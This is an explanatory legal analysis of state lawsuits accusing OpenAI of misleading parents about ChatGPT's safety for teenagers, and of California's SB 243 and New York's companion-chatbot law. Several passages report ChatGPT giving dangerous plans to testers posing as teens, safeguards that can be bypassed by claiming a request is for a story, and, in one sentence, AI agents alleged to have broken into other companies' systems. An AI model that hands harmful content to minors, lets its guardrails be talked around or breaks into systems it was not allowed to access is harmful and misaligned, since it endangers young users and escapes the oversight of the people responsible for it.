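Florida makes both kinds of claim in its *Complaint*. Under the state's consumer law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment". Florida's other claims require different proof of harm.

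| Claim | What Florida has to prove |
|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment |
| Unfair practice | Consumers suffered a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed |
| Negligence, design defect or failure to warn | OpenAI's conduct or product caused the damage |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Consumers relied on a false statement and suffered harm as a result |

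For the first claim, the state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, or even find a parent who believed a particular advertisement. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in his state had led him to sue, whereas a family could not bring a wrongful death case without one.

The states still describe several deaths in their complaints, mainly as evidence that the dangers were real and that OpenAI knew about them. Even if OpenAI persuaded a jury that one of those people would have died anyway, a state could still argue that the company should have told parents what the chatbot could write. Causation matters much less for civil penalties, which punish the violation itself, than for compensation to people who were hurt. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases in which the company should have known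 that its conduct was deceptive. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has spoken of "potentially billions of dollars". Reaching $1 billion would take 100,000 violations at the maximum rate, so the total depends heavily on whether the court counts advertisements, accounts or users.

OpenAI's other defences are also weaker against a deception claim. Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own marketing, and the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising. But some of the states' claims go beyond marketing. Florida says ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human qualities by using first-person pronouns and emotional language. KJZZ's *Arizona AG sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes kids to serious harms* (2026) reports a similar accusation that OpenAI hid features designed to simulate compassion. A court would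 have to examine the chatbot's replies to decide those claims, which would reopen the argument about whether the replies are protected speech.

### What OpenAI said and what the states say was true

News From The States reports that Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental control policy. The table lists that statement and others alongside some of the facts the states allege.

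| OpenAI's statement | State | Alleged facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Florida | Parents don't have to link accounts, and those who do get alerts only in "limited situations" |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Florida | The free version has no age verification, and testers posing as teenagers got dangerous plans after a brief warning |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Florida | A safety team that was promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power got 1% to 2% |
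| The app is suitable from age 12 or 13 | The October suits | ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, and some guardrails are easy to circumvent |
| ChatGPT is safe for children | Oregon | Users can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, and parents got no alert when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm |

(The last two statements are paraphrases.)

Florida's evidence for the first two statements is uneven. It cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that predate parental controls and age prediction, so they can't show that the current default settings fail. Florida's claim about age verification is also disputable, because OpenAI was already estimating users' ages when the state sued, though estimating age isn't the same as verifying it.

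Oregon's allegations are more direct because they concern the version OpenAI now offers to teenagers. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* points out that most of the October allegations may predate that version, although the states say it is far from clear that the newer version is less dangerous. If Oregon relies on the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of parental alerts, OpenAI will presumably object again that alerts take three hours to activate.

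Idaho explains how deception could harm consumers who never suffered a crisis. It says OpenAI led the public to believe that ChatGPT was, in Idaho's words, a "safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Idaho claims that people therefore trusted the chatbot more, used it more and gave it more personal information, which increased OpenAI's revenue. This harm is plausible, but the state would need evidence that safety claims affected people's choices, because many teenagers may have started using ChatGPT because it was free and did their homework.

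In *Raine*, OpenAI can respond to the family that the user broke its rules, but whether he did has little bearing here on whether the company described its safeguards fairly to parents. The ease of a bypass matters here because a parent who is told that the default settings keep teenagers safe would probably want to know that a child can get around some of them by saying a question is for a story. That doesn't disprove a more modest claim that the settings reduce the risk.

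### When a promise of safety can be false

This is the weakest point in the states' argument. Courts generally don't treat vague praise of a product, known as puffery, as a factual statement, because no evidence could show it to be true or false. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal case between competitors under a different law, the appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was not a statement of fact on its own. The slogan became misleading when Papa John's used it beside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't proved that the claims affected what people bought.

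"Core to our mission" is close to puffery. Florida can try to show that OpenAI didn't mean it, and the allegation about computing power helps because 20% and 2% are measurable. But the team worked on the long-term danger of AI that humans can't control, not on teenagers' conversations. Few parents choosing a homework tool would have heard of the pledge, and breaking a promise doesn't prove that it was dishonest when made.

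"Built with safety in mind" is almost as hard to disprove, since OpenAI plainly did some safety work. "Helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, because it means that the default settings for teenagers provide protection. Suppose testers sent the same requests to teenage accounts on default settings and to adult accounts, and got harmful replies 2% of the time on the teenage accounts and 10% on the adult ones. The default settings would have helped, though they didn't prevent every harmful reply. If both rates were 10%, the statement would be false as a description of the settings. It could also mislead if the settings worked well but many of the teenagers who had registered as adults never got them.

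The easiest promises to test are those about specific events, such as a promise that parents will receive an alert when their child is in danger. OpenAI's warning to parents that alerts have limits helps its defence, but a warning on a separate help page may not correct the impression an advertisement gives. A survey of parents who had seen both the advertisement and the warning could provide better evidence than lawyers' arguments about what the words mean.

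A state can also base its claims on what a company failed to disclose. Texas says that chatbots without adequate safeguards can produce harmful information and that users weren't told of the risk, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT carries a notice that it makes mistakes, but that is a much better warning about a wrong date in a history essay than about encouragement to a suicidal user. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company said that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. The state presents this as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger. The report also disclosed the danger publicly, though few ordinary users would read a technical report.

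Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.AI accuses the company's chatbot of posing as doctors. A claim to be a doctor is easier to test because it is a matter of fact. Character.AI says it has taken "robust steps" to make clear that its characters aren't real, so the case may depend on whether a reasonable user would still have believed them.

OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by describing its safeguards more carefully. It now says its safeguards for teenagers are designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and other material, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). A successful bypass doesn't contradict that statement. A company that promised nothing would be even harder to sue for deception, however poor its safeguards were.

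### What the states want and how OpenAI replies

All the states want money and court orders, though the orders differ. Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and from collecting data on children under 13 without notice and parental consent. It also seeks penalties, and damages that the court could triple. The eight states that sued in October want civil penalties and an end to misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly took unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that the states want OpenAI to change how ChatGPT treats young users and to give up the profits it made from those who were harmed. Texas seeks penalties and an injunction. Oregon wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035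 billion.

Arkansas also asks for a halt to testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards exist, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. The request comes from the part of the suits about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, not from the claim that OpenAI misled parents about its chatbot.

Misleading advertising is the easier claim to prove, but if a state proves only that, OpenAI could comply with an order by rewriting the advertisement and leaving ChatGPT as it is. To justify changes to the product, the states will probably have to rely more on their claims of unfair practices or public nuisance (unlawful harm to the health or safety of a community). Those claims revive much of the argument over what harm ChatGPT caused.

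OpenAI told Gold in June that minors "need significant protection". The company listed its age prediction tool, safer default settings and parental controls, and said that pointing to this work "will not bring a child back". After the October suits, it said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

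The average is a poor measure of how much the teenagers at greatest risk use ChatGPT. If 2% of teenagers used it for four hours a day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The figures do support OpenAI's broader point that a court order affecting every teenager would mostly affect ordinary schoolwork.

### From a general demand to a written duty

In September 2025, while reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company that it and the industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't prescribe a solution. "We leave it to them for the how," he said. "We're interested in the outcome" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, The San Francisco Standard, 2025).

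Dozens of attorneys general were more specific in a joint letter to OpenAI and other AI companies that December. They asked the companies to test chatbots for flattering and delusional replies before release, undergo outside audits that the auditors could publish without company approval, and directly notify users who had received harmful replies of this kind. The letter described what the officials thought existing law might require, but it created no new legal duty.

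California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) in October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that offer people in the state a "companion chatbot", which it defines as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

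The definition clearly fits Character.AI. ChatGPT is a less obvious case because people use it for many other things. But the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and it excludes business and productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else. A chatbot that remembers users and discusses their loneliness with them for months would probably qualify, even if most people use it for homework.

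A company covered by SB 243 may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, such as a hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. The company must also publish the protocol's details on its website.

The law adds duties toward users the company knows are minors. The company must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. A company that never checks ages may know of fewer minors and so owe these duties to fewer users. Courts may also have to decide whether a company knows a user's age when someone with an adult account tells the chatbot "I'm 13" and no employee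 sees the message.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must say how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful replies about them. The reports can't include personal information, and companies must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

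The number of referrals will be hard to interpret without the number that should have been made. If one company issued 1,000 referrals and missed 100 people, while another issued 2,000 and missed 2,000, the second would report twice as many referrals despite missing half the people who needed one. Unnecessary referrals would also raise the total. The reports should still show large changes at a single company, such as a sudden fall after a new model comes out.

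People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They still have to show that the violation caused their injury. The minimum award makes it worthwhile to sue when the injury is real but hard to value.

### How New York's law compares

New York's law on AI companions took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. It requires a similar protocol but defines the product more narrowly and relies on the attorney general for enforcement.

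| | California's SB 243 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining personal dialogue |
| Suicide protocol | Prevent harmful content and refer the user to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a crisis referral |
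| Three-hour reminders | For known minors | For all users |
| Annual report | From July 2027 | None |
| Who can sue | People injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 per day |

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT falls outside New York's definition because it doesn't usually ask emotional questions unprompted. That argument would be weaker in California. New York's maximum penalty for a month-long violation would be $450,000, regardless of how many users it affected. In California, 10,000 people with one valid claim each could recover a total of at least $10 million, but only if they sued.

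Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's law requires a company to alert a parent or have a person review a dangerous conversation. California's Adam's Law will cover parental alerts and age checks from July 2027. SB 243 and New York's law also focus on suicide and self-harm, so the protocols they require would not have to address a user whose delusions or eating disorder worsened without any mention of self-harm.

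### What changes when the duty is in writing

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury must decide what a reasonable company would have done, usually with the help of experts who disagree. Under SB 243, the jury can start with questions that records may answer, such as whether the company had a protocol, whether it had published the details, and whether a referral appeared when the user expressed suicidal thoughts.

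The last answer could matter beyond SB 243, because a breach of the law could support a claim of negligence per se. Several ChatGPT plaintiffs already make that claim, but they rely on California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide. Breaching SB 243's duty to show a crisis hotline requires no such intent, so it should be much easier to prove. Adam Raine died before SB 243 took effect. Mathias Habib's alleged conversation about ending his life took place almost three months after it took effect, but he lived in Lebanon, and a court would have to decide whether the law protects users outside California.

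The Youth AI Safety Institute's broadest measure of referrals included advice to see a psychiatrist, which probably wouldn't satisfy SB 243 on its own. A hotline that the app shows beside the reply might satisfy it. Testers who want to help courts will therefore need to record what appeared on the screen as well as what the model wrote.

The statute doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. If someone expresses suicidal thoughts ten times and the chatbot refers them to a hotline seven times, a court could find three violations, or it could decide that the company complied because it maintained a sensible protocol that sometimes failed. The statute also doesn't specify how to treat a user who claims to be writing a story. A company that read the ban on suicide-related content too broadly might refuse to help a novelist or someone grieving for a friend.

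The protocol SB 243 requires must prevent harmful content, so referrals alone wouldn't be enough. A company could cite its compliance to argue that it had been careful, but the law expressly preserves its other legal duties.

A published protocol could also help with deception claims. A court can check the records to test a statement that the app displays a hotline whenever someone expresses suicidal thoughts, but it can test very little in a phrase like "built with safety in mind." Companies will have an incentive to describe their protocols cautiously, but they must still publish them.

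### The case for one national standard

OpenAI responded to the lawsuits by saying it would work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a fair criticism of regulation by lawsuit, because an order against OpenAI would not change other chatbots, and some teenagers might switch to one with weaker protections. Eleven state courts could also reach different conclusions about the same slogan. The states can point to Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026, which ended claims by nearly every state over harm to children. The settlement's safety measures bind only Meta, although the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

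SB 243 already applies to every covered company that serves Californians, so a state law can set rules for the whole industry. The argument for a federal law is that many different state laws are costly and confusing to follow. A chatbot might count as a companion in California but not in New York, and a company would have to follow different rules on reminders, reports and age checks. Large companies can afford lawyers for each state more easily than small ones can. A federal law would also protect teenagers in states that have not passed a law.

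This argument is stronger for rules that conflict than for rules that merely differ. A company can comply with both states' reminder rules by showing all users a notice every three hours. But it would have a problem if one state required it to alert a parent and another forbade it to share what the child had said.

The attorneys general mainly object to waiting for Congress. Kris Kobach of Kansas said members of Congress had submitted more than 150 bills on the subject, most of which hadn't received even a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). He called it "foolish" to wait while more people were harmed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that consumer protection law already applies to AI. OpenAI has backed one federal bill, the Kids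 Online Safety Act, which could require it to change the design of its products.

The effect of a federal law would depend on whether it set a minimum that states could exceed or replaced their laws altogether. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, and called for a national framework that would override many of them. He said the framework should leave state child-safety laws in place. That exception would probably preserve SB 243's special rules for minors, but it might not preserve the suicide protocol's protections for adults.
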